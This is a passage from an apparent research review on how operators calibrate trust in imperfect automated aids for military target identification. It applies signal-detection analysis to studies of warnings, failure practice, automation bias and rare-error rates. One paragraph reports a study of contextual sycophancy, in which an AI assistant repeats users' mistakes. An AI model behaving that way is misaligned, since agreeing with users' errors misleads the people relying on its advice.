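An aid has its own criterion, the threshold at which it alerts, and both this threshold and the aid's sensitivity affect joint performance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* credits Pollack and Madans (1964) with the first studies of how an alerting system's design affects joint performance, and Sorkin and Woods (1985) with a detailed analysis. If the designers of the aid in the worked example lower its threshold, so that it labels 97 per cent of enemies and 25 per cent of friendly aircraft "enemy", its d′ is still about 2.56, but the operator's best criteria move from −1.46 and +1.46 to about −0.90 and +2.15. The operator should therefore trust the aid less than before when it alerts and more when it does not.

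Designers of mine-hunting systems usually choose a low detection threshold because missing a mine is so dangerous. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton varied the number of false alarms in an underwater mine-detection task. Participants who didn't know the false-alarm rate changed their response bias as that rate changed. Those who knew it trusted the system more and had a steadier bias.

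Knocton suggests that disclosure may improve trust and reliance, but the informed participants' steadier bias was not necessarily better. The ideal criterion changes with an aid's false-alarm rate, so the uninformed participants may have been adapting sensibly and the informed ones too little. Deciding between these interpretations requires knowing the ideal criterion for each false-alarm rate.

### Soldiers in virtual reality

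*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a US Army experiment in which the consequences of error are central. Thirty-six active-duty soldiers, 29 of whom remained in the analysis, watched a figure walk towards them in virtual reality and judged from its camouflage whether it was friendly or an enemy. In one condition the aid only drew a box around the figure. In two others it added a changing estimate of the threat, shown as a bar or as a row of ten dots.

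When the camouflage was unmistakable and the figure started nearby, soldiers with only the box were wrong in about 10 per cent of their "enemy" answers and 34 per cent of their "friendly" answers. Gardony and colleagues call this a conservative bias and attribute it to military training, such as the rule to avoid friendly fire. Their explanation is reasonable, although they had no civilian group for comparison. A positive criterion is correct if shooting a friend is the worse mistake.

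For figures that started further away, the threat displays removed the bias, and the researchers conclude that soldiers trust the aid more when they can't see well. But the error rates suggest that the bias disappeared because "enemy" answers became less accurate, with almost no improvement in "friendly" ones. With only the box, 18 per cent of "enemy" answers and 38 per cent of "friendly" answers were wrong, compared with 33 and 37 per cent with the dots. These estimates are imprecise and the difference may be due to chance, but the displays did not clearly improve overall accuracy either. Since the study modelled error rates instead of d′ and c, and did not report how accurate the threat estimates were, readers can't tell whether the soldiers moved closer to the ideal criterion or further from it.

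### Assumptions that can fail

The formulas for d′ and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If the enemy flies several types of aircraft, the curve for enemy aircraft may be wider. Suppose it is one and a half times as wide, and an operator answers "enemy" for 75 per cent of enemy aircraft and 16 per cent of friendly aircraft, which gives a d′ of 1.67. The operator could move to 50 and 2.3 per cent, which gives a d′ of 2.0, just by becoming stricter, without getting any better at telling the aircraft apart. Instructors can test the assumption by asking trainees to grade their answers from "certainly friendly" to "certainly enemy". Each grade then serves as a separate cut-off. If the curves are equally wide, z(H) and z(F) rise by equal amounts from one cut-off to the next.

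The worked example also assumes that the operator and the aid make mistakes independently. An experimenter can guarantee this in a simulated dot task, but in the field, haze that obscures the camera's picture makes both the aid and the operator more likely to err. In the field example, the operator's first reading was wrong for 145 of the 1,000 aircraft and the aid's label was wrong for 55. Independent mistakes would have coincided on about eight aircraft, but they coincided on 19. When the aid is more accurate and the two share mistakes, the operator's own view adds less than the formula assumes, so an ideal operator would follow the aid more closely. An evaluator who assumed independence could then mistake good judgment for over-reliance.

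Perfect scores need a correction because z is infinite for rates of 0 and 1. Bartlett and McCarley used a common one that adds 0.5 to each count, which makes a rate (count + 0.5) ÷ (total + 1). The corrected score depends on the length of the test. A trainee who rejects all five of an aid's errors gets a z of 1.38, while one who rejects all fifty gets 2.33.

Short tests are especially a problem for estimating the criterion after an "enemy" label, because its false-alarm rate comes only from friendly aircraft that the aid has mislabelled. A session of 200 aircraft with the worked example's aid would include ten such aircraft. Evaluators should report the counts alongside d′ and c, and compare trainees only on tests of the same length.

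## What practice with a failing aid changes

An instructor who wants trainees to catch more of an aid's errors can warn them that it fails, have them practice with it while it fails, or drill them in checking its labels. In signal-detection terms, a warning mostly lowers the criterion for rejecting a label, because it gives trainees a reason to doubt the label but no new evidence. Drill in checking should raise sensitivity (d′). The effect of practice with a failing aid is harder to predict. It might only make trainees warier, or it might get them to look at evidence they had stopped checking.

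Much of the evidence on practice with failing aids comes from experiments at a Berlin laboratory, where engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. That task is very different from targeting, but the aid's errors closely resemble those of a targeting aid. A fault that raises no alarm resembles a launcher with no box around it, and a wrong diagnosis resembles a bus labelled "launcher".

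### Warnings and general instruction

The Berlin researchers warned all their students that the aid could fail, so their experiments can't show what the warning did, only what experiencing failures added to it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested warnings directly in three experiments set in a medical context. In the first, people were told an AI system's error rate, stated either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Those told the risk of error followed fewer wrong recommendations. In the second, a general message about AI errors and biases made people less likely to pick up the system's bias. In the third, the warning gave only partial protection.

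The first result is encouraging, but if the wording changed what people did, at least one group was responding badly, because "right 95 per cent of the time" and "wrong 5 per cent of the time" justify the same behaviour. An instructor would also need the false override rate to tell whether a warning had improved reliance or only made people reject the aid's advice more often.

The evidence for longer AI courses is weaker than their length might suggest. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. Consulting them was optional, and about 70 per cent of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's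 *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

The trial randomised the errors and not the training, so it can't show whether the course helped. The 14-point gap combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the comparison group had on every case. The doctors given some bad advice put the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, against 91 per cent in the comparison group. If they matched the comparison group on the three cases with good advice, they were right about 62 per cent of the time on the three with bad advice. A group without ChatGPT would have shown how far that falls below what the doctors could manage alone.

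Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, measured people before and after training. Sixty participants ranked items in survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They received either general training in prompting or training about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with its user. After the training, the assistant repeated fewer of the participants' mistakes, but errors still carried through the conversation. The training improved the advice by changing how people asked for it, so it would be little use with an aid that labels aircraft without receiving the operator's opinion. It would matter more for a commander who questions a chatbot about a proposed strike.

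### Practice with missed faults

Bahner and colleagues ran their experiment over two days. Students spent a four-hour session on the first day learning to identify and manage faults by hand. On the second day, the experimenters introduced the aid, told everyone that it might fail and that they should cross-check it, and then gave them ten practice faults in three 20-minute units.

For 12 of the students, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten faults correctly. For the other 11, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done. They therefore got feedback as well as experience of the aid failing, which is more than many operators get when an aid fails in the field.

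The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, with two missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
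| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

The groups were very small. The 18 per cent is two students out of 11. The other group's percentages fit eight out of ten and then two out of nine, so the counts seem to leave out two or three of its 12 members. Even so, the difference at the first missed fault is hard to attribute to chance (p < 0.01).

By the second missed fault, the difference between the groups had disappeared. The trained group did as well as before, and the warned group had caught up, apparently because it had now seen the aid fail. Training therefore had a measured benefit only on the first miss, which may be the most important one if the aid has missed a missile launcher.

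The warned students could catch up only because they could find out what they had missed. A fault in a life-support system gets worse until a reading leaves its permitted range. If a launcher drives out of view without the aid marking it, the operator gets no similar signal, and could work for months without learning that the aid had overlooked several. Untrained operators may therefore take much longer to catch up in the field than the warned students did in Berlin.

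The trained students also opened more readings during quiet periods, before the aid had failed in the test. An instructor could measure such a change without waiting for an error. It is less certain that the extra checking helped students notice the fault the aid missed, since those who noticed it had not checked significantly more than those who didn't.

Practice with missed faults did not change how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings relevant to checking a diagnosis, and the 17 students who followed the wrong diagnosis were split almost evenly between them. About four in five of these students had not opened all the readings that would have exposed the error.

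### Practice with wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published another experiment in 2008, with 24 participants and a similar simulation, but here the aid's failures in training were wrong diagnoses. Participants who had experienced such failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures might occur.

Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 paper by the same three researchers, in which students who had practised with wrong diagnoses were no more watchful than others while the aid was silent. As with missed faults, practice made students more careful only about the function they had seen fail.

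About 21 per cent of the participants in the wrong-diagnosis experiment followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, compared with 74 per cent in the missed-fault experiment. Both figures combine trained and untrained participants, so the gap does not show an effect of practice. Baselines also vary widely. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 43 per cent of students followed the aid the first time it was wrong, and the same laboratory, using versions of one simulation, has produced rates from about 20 to 75 per cent. A pass mark borrowed from another experiment would therefore mean very little, and a course can be judged only against an untrained group that takes the same test.

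The best evidence that encountering a wrong diagnosis prevents later mistakes comes from a larger experiment with such a comparison. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey reported it in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*, and it appeared again in 2012 as the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues. All 88 students first passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. They then practised briefly with the aid, which was always right during practice, and were warned to cross-check it anyway.

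The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. The aid gave two of the groups a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave each group either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that final diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| First failure they had met | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
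| Second failure they had met | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, 20 per cent of students followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first failure and 5 per cent when it was the second. A single failure was enough to produce this difference, which is statistically significant but amounts to seven people. The number of correct diagnoses between the two failures had no significant effect, but so few students made errors that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

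After the early failure, students' trust ratings fell sharply and took about twenty correct diagnoses to return to their starting level. Checking did not drop back as trust recovered. Over the whole session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97 per cent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent for those who hadn't. An instructor who relied on a trust questionnaire at the end of the session might have concluded that the lesson had worn off, even though students were still checking the diagnoses as it had intended.

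The difference in checking is small compared with the fall in errors, and the two groups took about equally long to verify a diagnosis. The aid's early failure may have improved students' attention to the readings they opened more than it increased the number they opened. Some students opened every necessary reading without taking it in, which would be consistent with this explanation, but there were too few of them to test it.

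### A narrow lesson

The Berlin students were tested within hours of seeing the aid fail, but Sauer and colleagues (2016) waited a week after training to test their participants. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control system. One version of its aid was fully reliable, one detected faults but misdiagnosed them, and one failed to detect them. During the three-hour test, the aid misdiagnosed one fault and missed another.

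People who had trained with an aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Overall, wrong diagnoses led to many more errors than missed faults did. Training left the groups with different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test.

In training with missed faults, every diagnosis the aid offered was correct, so trainees who learned to doubt the aid when it reported no fault, but to accept its diagnoses, had judged it accurately. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity, and Bahner and colleagues regard it as desirable for that reason. It is therefore a little unfair to say that the participants failed to generalise. The fault was in the sample of errors, which taught them about an aid that differed from the one they were tested with.

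As a remedy, Bahner and colleagues suggest that training include failures of every function the aid performs. For an aid that identifies aircraft, this would mean practice with enemy aircraft labelled "friendly", friendly aircraft labelled "enemy" and aircraft the aid doesn't mark at all. Trainees who practise only with the most dramatic mistake, such as a friendly aircraft labelled "enemy", could remain just as likely to accept a wrong "friendly" label.

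It is uncertain how narrow the lesson is. These experiments compared whole functions, an alarm and a diagnosis, which students could easily tell apart on the screen. They did not test whether practice with an aid's mistakes in haze makes operators alert to its mistakes in glare, or whether practice with mislabelled buses helps with mislabelled tractors. If practice does not carry over in such cases, a software update that changes where the aid goes wrong would make some of the practice obsolete, and operators would need new scenarios.

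### Practising the check

Practice with a failing aid can make people check it, but checking doesn't help if they can't interpret what they see. The Berlin students had learned to diagnose faults by hand before they used the aid, so lack of skill was probably a minor problem for them. Lack of skill was a major problem for the French military aircrew in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, an experiment by Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026).

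Forty aircrew, aged about 24 on average, flew a 15-minute low-level route in a virtual-reality cockpit. Every 90 seconds, a display showed a target and a reference object, supposedly from a drone flying alongside, with a short statement about where one was relative to the other. They had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half the statements were wrong.

After this first flight, 18 of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer judging 160 more statements, again half of them wrong. After each answer, the screen showed whether they had been right and added a compass to help them see why. The other 22 went home. Everyone flew again a day later.

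| | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

The untrained group's fall in errors was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and the trained group improved significantly more. Guessing would produce 50 per cent errors, so both groups began at chance. If the trained aircrew made the two kinds of mistake equally often, their d′ rose from about 0.1 to 1.35, while the untrained group's reached about 0.35. The skill also carried over from a quiet desk to a cockpit where people were flying at low level, which is encouraging because competing tasks often make people worse at checking automation.

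Hurault and colleagues conclude that training can improve how aircrew process a drone's proposals. Their results support this for checking skill, at least a day later, but provide little evidence about reliance. The error rate counts both accepting wrong statements and rejecting correct ones, so someone who distrusts the drone can score the same 25 per cent as someone who hardly questions it.

Like the advice given to the West Point cadets, the drone's proposals were wrong half the time, in the practice and in both flights, so aircrew had no reason to favour accepting them. If the drone were right 95 per cent of the time, aircrew who correctly judged 75 per cent of both right and wrong proposals would reject nearly 240 of the 950 correct proposals in every 1,000. They would do better to accept every proposal unless they had strong evidence against it, but the training did not teach them when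 to do that. The experiment did not test their reliance at realistic failure rates.

*The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes an American experiment that compared practice in the work itself with training designed to calibrate trust. Sixty people worked in pairs, ten pairs for each type of training, to photograph ground targets with a simulated drone. They believed an autonomous agent was flying it, but a researcher in another room played the agent from a script. Each pair completed five 40-minute missions. The last four missions each contained two failures, some in the agent's behaviour and some in the equipment.

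The trust-calibration training consisted of a warning and one staged malfunction. Crews learned from slides that the agent was still in development, that it made mistakes and that they would need to persist with it. During a practice mission the agent was slow to respond, and a researcher told the crew to send the message again because the agent might be malfunctioning. A second group received no such warning, but in their practice mission the agent asked for or passed on important information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The third group had only basic training.

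After the last mission, the crews with calibration training agreed more than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot", but a longer questionnaire showed no such difference. These crews were no better than the crews with basic training at overcoming the agent's failures. The crews who had practised with a prompter agent overcame more of these failures than the basic group and processed targets more efficiently. Johnson and colleagues' explanation is that early sharing of information became a habit across the crew. However, they had expected the prompter training to help with equipment failures, and it didn't, so their explanation needs a further test.

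"Calibration" probably overstates what happened to trust. All the crews met the same scripted failures, and those who had heard that the agent was unfinished ended up trusting it most, but the results don't show that their higher trust was more accurate. They may simply have forgiven the agent more readily. The crews also had no other way to fly the drone, so they could show how well they worked around the agent but not how well they judged when to rely on it.

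### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey usually cited for pessimism about training, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The evidence supports this if it means that no course will eliminate the bias. Two of the 44 students who had already seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed the next wrong one, and two of the 11 who had practised with faults the aid missed still overlooked one.

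If the review means that training makes no difference, the Berlin results contradict it. A single failure cut the share of students who followed a wrong diagnosis from 20 to 5 per cent. Manzey co-wrote the review and helped run those experiments, so the conflict is not between rival research groups. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues suggested that training might include experience of failures. A large reduction in the number of operators who accept a wrong label would be valuable to a defence ministry, even if some still did.

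The review's explanation of automation bias is more useful than its conclusion about training. It attributes much of the bias to where people direct their attention, particularly when several tasks compete for it. If so, a lecture about an aid's limits should do little for operators who already know the limits but don't check the aid. Practice with a failing aid should help more because it gives them a reason to check, but only the function that failed. The results for missed faults and wrong diagnoses fit this explanation quite well.

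Instructors also cannot control some causes of bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. If a targeting console needs one click to accept a label and five to reject it, operators may drift back towards accepting labels, whatever they practised in the simulator.

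The evidence for failure practice is weak on how long its effects last. Manzey and colleagues note that people's use of automation develops over months and years in real work, while their experiments had to compress it into a few hours. Sauer's experiment had the longest delay among these studies, one week, after which people who had practised with the wrong kind of failure were still very vulnerable when the aid failed.

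It is even less certain whether failure practice makes people more likely to reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues suspect that whatever makes West Point cadets less prone to follow wrong advice does not make them readier to take correct advice. Their way of counting rejected advice can't establish this, but the concern applies to any course that teaches doubt. The Berlin experiments don't settle the question, because the reported results of the missed-fault experiment and the one with 88 students don't include how often people rejected a correct diagnosis. A student who had learned to reject every diagnosis would have made no commission errors in either experiment.

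## Why results at high failure rates may not hold when failures are rare

Scenario designers include many failures in training to save time. If an aid is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a trainee must judge about 1,000 labels to meet 20 errors, which takes nearly three hours at ten seconds a label. If half the labels are wrong, 40 labels are enough and the session takes less than seven minutes. The French aircrew who practised checking a drone's statements trained at this higher failure rate. But a trainee who calibrates perfectly to it is miscalibrated for the field, where failures are rarer.

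### The same skill at different failure rates

Suppose an operator tells the aid's wrong labels from its right ones with a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and following a wrong label is exactly as bad as rejecting a right one. The earlier formula for the best criterion then becomes:

c* = ½ × ln (right labels ÷ wrong labels)

With half the labels wrong, the criterion c* is 0. The bell curve for wrong labels peaks one standard deviation above 0 and the curve for right labels peaks one standard deviation below it, so the operator catches 84 per cent of the errors but also rejects 16 per cent of the right labels. With 2 per cent wrong, there are 49 right labels for each wrong one and c* rises to 1.95. The operator then catches only 17 per cent of the errors but rejects only about one right label in 600.

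| Failure rate | Best criterion | Errors caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row and adapts perfectly to the failure rate. An evaluator who saw the error detection rate fall from 84 to 17 per cent might well conclude, wrongly, that the training had worn off.

An operator who kept the simulator's criterion in the field would catch 17 of the 20 errors in 1,000 labels but reject 155 correct labels, so nine in ten of their rejections would be mistakes. They would misidentify 159 aircraft, compared with 18 at the best criterion and 20 if they accepted every label unread. Even perfect calibration would prevent only two misidentifications per 1,000 labels, which is a reason to ask whether reviewing the labels is worth an operator's time.

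Those totals treat the two mistakes as equally bad. With unequal costs put back into the full formula, the results at a failure rate of 2 per cent are:

| Cost of a missed error | Best criterion | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct labels rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false override | 1.95 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 times a false override | 0.79 | 12 | 36 |
| 49 times a false override | 0 | 17 | 155 |

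At 49 times, the cost of an error exactly offsets its rarity. The best criterion returns to 0 and the best detection rate to 84 per cent, so an operator who kept the simulator's habits would be right, but only by luck. The detection rate alone therefore cannot prove that calibration is good or poor. Evaluators have to state the costs before the test, because someone who picks them afterwards can justify almost any result.

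The relative weight given to following a wrong label and rejecting a correct one may need to differ between labels. An operator who follows a wrong "enemy" label fires on a friend, while one who rejects a correct "enemy" label lets an enemy pass. The consequences are reversed for "friendly" labels, where rejecting a correct label means firing on a friend. A commander who mainly fears friendly fire should therefore want operators to reject "enemy" labels more readily than "friendly" ones.

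### From too much rejection to too little checking

How operators' reliance changes after training depends on whether they find out which labels were wrong. With prompt feedback, they could adjust quickly, because five correct labels in a row are about 29 times as likely from an aid that is wrong 2 per cent of the time as from one that is wrong half the time.

Operators in the field seldom get such feedback. They might instead judge the aid by their own decisions, counting each label they reject as an error and each label they accept as correct. The next table shows what happens when an operator does this with the same d′ of 2 and equal costs, while the aid's real failure rate stays at 2 per cent. After every 1,000 labels, the operator re-estimates the failure rate and adopts the criterion that would be best if the estimate were true.

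| Labels | Failure rate the operator assumes | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct labels rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 50% | 17 | 155 |
| Second 1,000 | 17% | 12 | 36 |
| Third 1,000 | 4.8% | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth 1,000 | 1.2% | 2 | 1 |
| Fifth 1,000 | 0.3% | Under 1 | 0 |

At first the operator rejects far too many labels. As their estimate of the aid's error rate falls, they loosen their criterion for accepting labels. They keep loosening it after it is roughly right, because they count each error they miss as another success for the aid. By the end they accept almost everything. An evaluator who tested this operator only once, around the 3,500th label, would see near-perfect calibration.

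This calculation is not a forecast, because real operators hear about some of their mistakes. They may also stop looking at the aircraft, which would lower d′ as well as raise the criterion. But there is some evidence for both phases.

The first phase resembles an experiment in which an aid improves. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed data from 80 online workers who judged whether images contained more orange or more blue. After answering, participants saw an aid's advice and could change their answer. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the rest.

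The switch rate rose by about two percentage points with each ten-point improvement in the aid and fell by about three with each ten-point decline. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between the groups was. Trust ratings hardly changed in either group. The aid that improved went from worthless to always right, so ideal users would have gone from never switching to always switching. The actual rise of about ten points was in the right direction but very small.

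Feedback doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) gave 80 people a similar task and told them the right answer after every image. People who started with a poor aid still trusted it less throughout than people who started with a perfect one, even after the poor aid had become perfect and the perfect aid had fallen to chance. A simulator in which the aid fails often could leave trainees with a similarly poor first impression. However, nobody told these participants that the aid had changed, whereas an instructor can tell trainees that the field version fails less often.

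The second phase may not need a long run of correct outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent and 46 per cent correctly.

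These radiologists followed many wrong suggestions even though nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so frequent failures don't guarantee watchfulness. The study can't show whether the ten good suggestions at the start contributed to this, because every reader saw them. In the Berlin experiment with 88 students, it made no significant difference whether the aid had given five or twenty correct diagnoses before a wrong one.

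### What happens when targets are rare

Most of the evidence about rarity comes from experiments on rare targets. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search simulated baggage for threats. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the bags contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the prevalence effect.

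Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes how researchers slipped test cases into the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist breast-screening practice, bringing the share of cases that showed cancer to about 1 per cent. No radiologist reported noticing that a case didn't belong. The practice missed a larger share of cancers than six of its members did in a laboratory session where cancers were common. Being in a laboratory may also have made the six more careful, but this is about as close as research gets to comparing a simulator with the field.

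How often each type of target appears matters as well as the overall rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. If people miss rare kinds of aid error in the same way, a simulator in which the aid keeps labelling buses as launchers could leave trainees poor at catching a kind of error they have seen only once.

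The effect does not always occur. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a medical search task in which even novices did not miss rare lesions more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. An aid's most blatant errors may likewise remain easy to catch even when they are rare.

### Training at one rate and testing at another

Those studies compare performance at different rates, but an instructor needs to know what happens to people who train at one rate and work at another. Madhavan, Gonzalez and Brown (2013), in *The Impact of Target Base Rate on Training and Transfer of Learning*, tested this with students searching X-ray images of luggage for metal tools and sharp glass. Targets appeared in 100, 50 or 20 per cent of the training bags, depending on the group, and students got feedback after every bag. Everyone then searched 100 bags, 20 per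 cent of which contained a target. No one was told the rates.

Study 1 had 36 participants and used the same objects in training and the test. Study 2 had 33 and introduced new objects in the test. Study 3 had 34 and also used new objects, but varied the length of training so that each group saw 100 targets.

| Result in the test | Trained at 100% | Trained at 50% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
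| Study 1: targets found | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Study 1: false alarms | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Study 2: targets found | 72% | 56% | 48% |
| Study 2: false alarms | 42% | 19% | 17% |
| Study 3: targets found | 69% | 59% | 61% |
| Study 3: false alarms | 33% | 20% | 16% |

(For the group trained at 20 per cent in Study 2, the paper's text gives a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent and its table gives 2 per cent. The group's reported d′ of about 1 fits the first figure, while 2 per cent would imply a d′ of about 2.)

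The training rate made little difference with familiar objects. With new objects in Study 2, people who had trained with a target in every bag found more targets but raised many more false alarms, and their d′ was no better than the other groups'. Their criterion, by the formula used earlier, was about −0.2, compared with 0.5 for those who had trained at 20 per cent, so they had mostly learned to expect a target.

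In 100 bags, this habit would find about five more targets but raise 20 more false alarms. It is the better habit only if missing a target is more than about four times as bad as stopping a harmless bag. The relative harm of the two errors therefore matters as much in judging this experiment as in the worked example.

The middle group's results are more reassuring for simulator designers. In both studies with new objects, training at 50 per cent did not produce significantly more false alarms than training at 20 per cent. The people who did badly had never seen a harmless bag in training, which is like training with an aid that is always wrong, and no sensible course would do that. But each group had only about 11 people, and 20 per cent is far from rare. The test was also too short to show whether the habits faded.

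Madhavan and colleagues conclude that the number of targets people see in training matters more than the rate. Study 3 gives this some support, since the groups' hit rates no longer differed significantly once everyone had seen 100 targets. However, the group trained at 20 per cent searched 500 bags to see that many, while the group trained at 100 per cent searched 100, so the extra practice may have helped. On this view, a scenario with many failures is useful for teaching what an aid's errors look like, but it teaches people poorly how often to expect them.

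### From rare targets to rare errors

It is reasonable to infer that these results apply to an aid's errors, because an operator looking for wrong labels is also searching for something that seldom appears. But unlike someone searching a bag, the operator starts with the aid's answer. When the aid labels an aircraft, it also shows the operator where to look, which may make a rare error easier to find than a rare target.

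The most direct evidence comes from Sibley and colleagues' experiment on near-perfect automation. Participants watched three automated search feeds, and within 40 minutes the automation made its only miss and its only false alarm. The miss was caught by 34 per cent of participants and the false alarm by 67 per cent.

Trust in the automation rose among participants who overlooked its failures and fell among those who noticed them. This is consistent with people counting unnoticed errors as successes, as the operator in the earlier table does. A trainee's trust may therefore rise because they have missed errors.

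The experiment shows that people often overlook a rare failure, but it doesn't show that rarity was the cause, because no group saw the same failures often. The 2019 experiment by Foroughi and colleagues compared displays with different failure rates and found about the same detection rate on each, but participants watched all the displays at once. Neither experiment gave the same error to two separate groups, one using an aid that often fails and the other using an aid that almost never does.

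Marquez and Ramirez's *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance* describes a NASA experiment that gave separate groups different failure rates. Ten pilots practised Moon landings in a motion simulator, with a fault in half the landings. Five then flew 32 test landings with a fault in 25 per cent, and the other five flew 32 with a fault in 75 per cent. The pilots had to notice each fault and say whether it was in a thruster or the radar.

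Pilots who met frequent faults correctly diagnosed 92.5 per cent of them and raised false alarms on 14 per cent of the other landings. Pilots who met fewer faults diagnosed about 80 per cent and raised false alarms on about 19 per cent. (The paper's text gives 87.5 per cent for correct diagnoses in this second group, but its table of averages implies 80.) Sensitivity was higher in the first group, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and the criterion did not differ.

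The criterion stayed steady even though the best criteria for the two groups were about one unit apart. Both groups had trained at 50 per cent, and they may have carried that criterion into the test, as a trainee might carry one from a simulator into the field. With five pilots in each group, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a real shift. Practice may partly explain the difference in sensitivity, since one group met 24 faults during the test and the other only eight. Marquez and Ramirez put the faults in the spacecraft and kept the automation perfectly reliable, so their results concern rare spacecraft faults, not rare errors by an aid.

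### Steady and changing failure rates

The steadiness of the failure rate may matter as much as its level. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored four gauges for malfunctions. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the automation caught either 14 or nine of them. For some participants, that number stayed the same throughout. For others, it alternated every ten minutes. Participants had to catch whatever the automation missed.

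Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, report that people whose automation alternated between higher and lower reliability were soon catching more than 80 per cent of its misses. People whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer, and it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two or seven malfunctions every ten minutes. The gap between the groups opened after about 20 minutes. When the automation shut down completely for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still didn't catch up. There was no gap when people had only the gauges to watch.

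People who had to catch seven malfunctions every ten minutes were no more watchful than people who had to catch two, which counts against the idea that frequent failures keep operators alert. An instructor who makes an aid fail every third time, hour after hour, could be training complacency despite the frequent failures.

The experiment also suggests how good training results could mislead. Instructors often vary scenarios to keep them interesting, and trainees may stay watchful because the aid's performance keeps changing. If the fielded aid then performs steadily, they could become less watchful even if its average failure rate is the same. This is a conjecture, because nobody in the experiment moved from changing automation to steady automation. The experiment also can't show what happens when an aid almost never fails, because the lower of the automation's two miss rates was 12.5 per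 cent.

### An accurate aid whose alerts are often wrong

When targets are rare, an aid can be right nearly all the time and still raise many false alerts. In the earlier example, the share of "enemy" labels that were wrong rose from 5 per cent in the simulator to 33 per cent in the field, while the share for "friendly" labels fell from 10 to 1 per cent. An operator with a d′ of 2 who weighed all mistakes equally should therefore change in opposite directions for the two labels:

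| | Errors to catch in the simulator | Errors to catch in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "enemy" labels | 33% | 74% |
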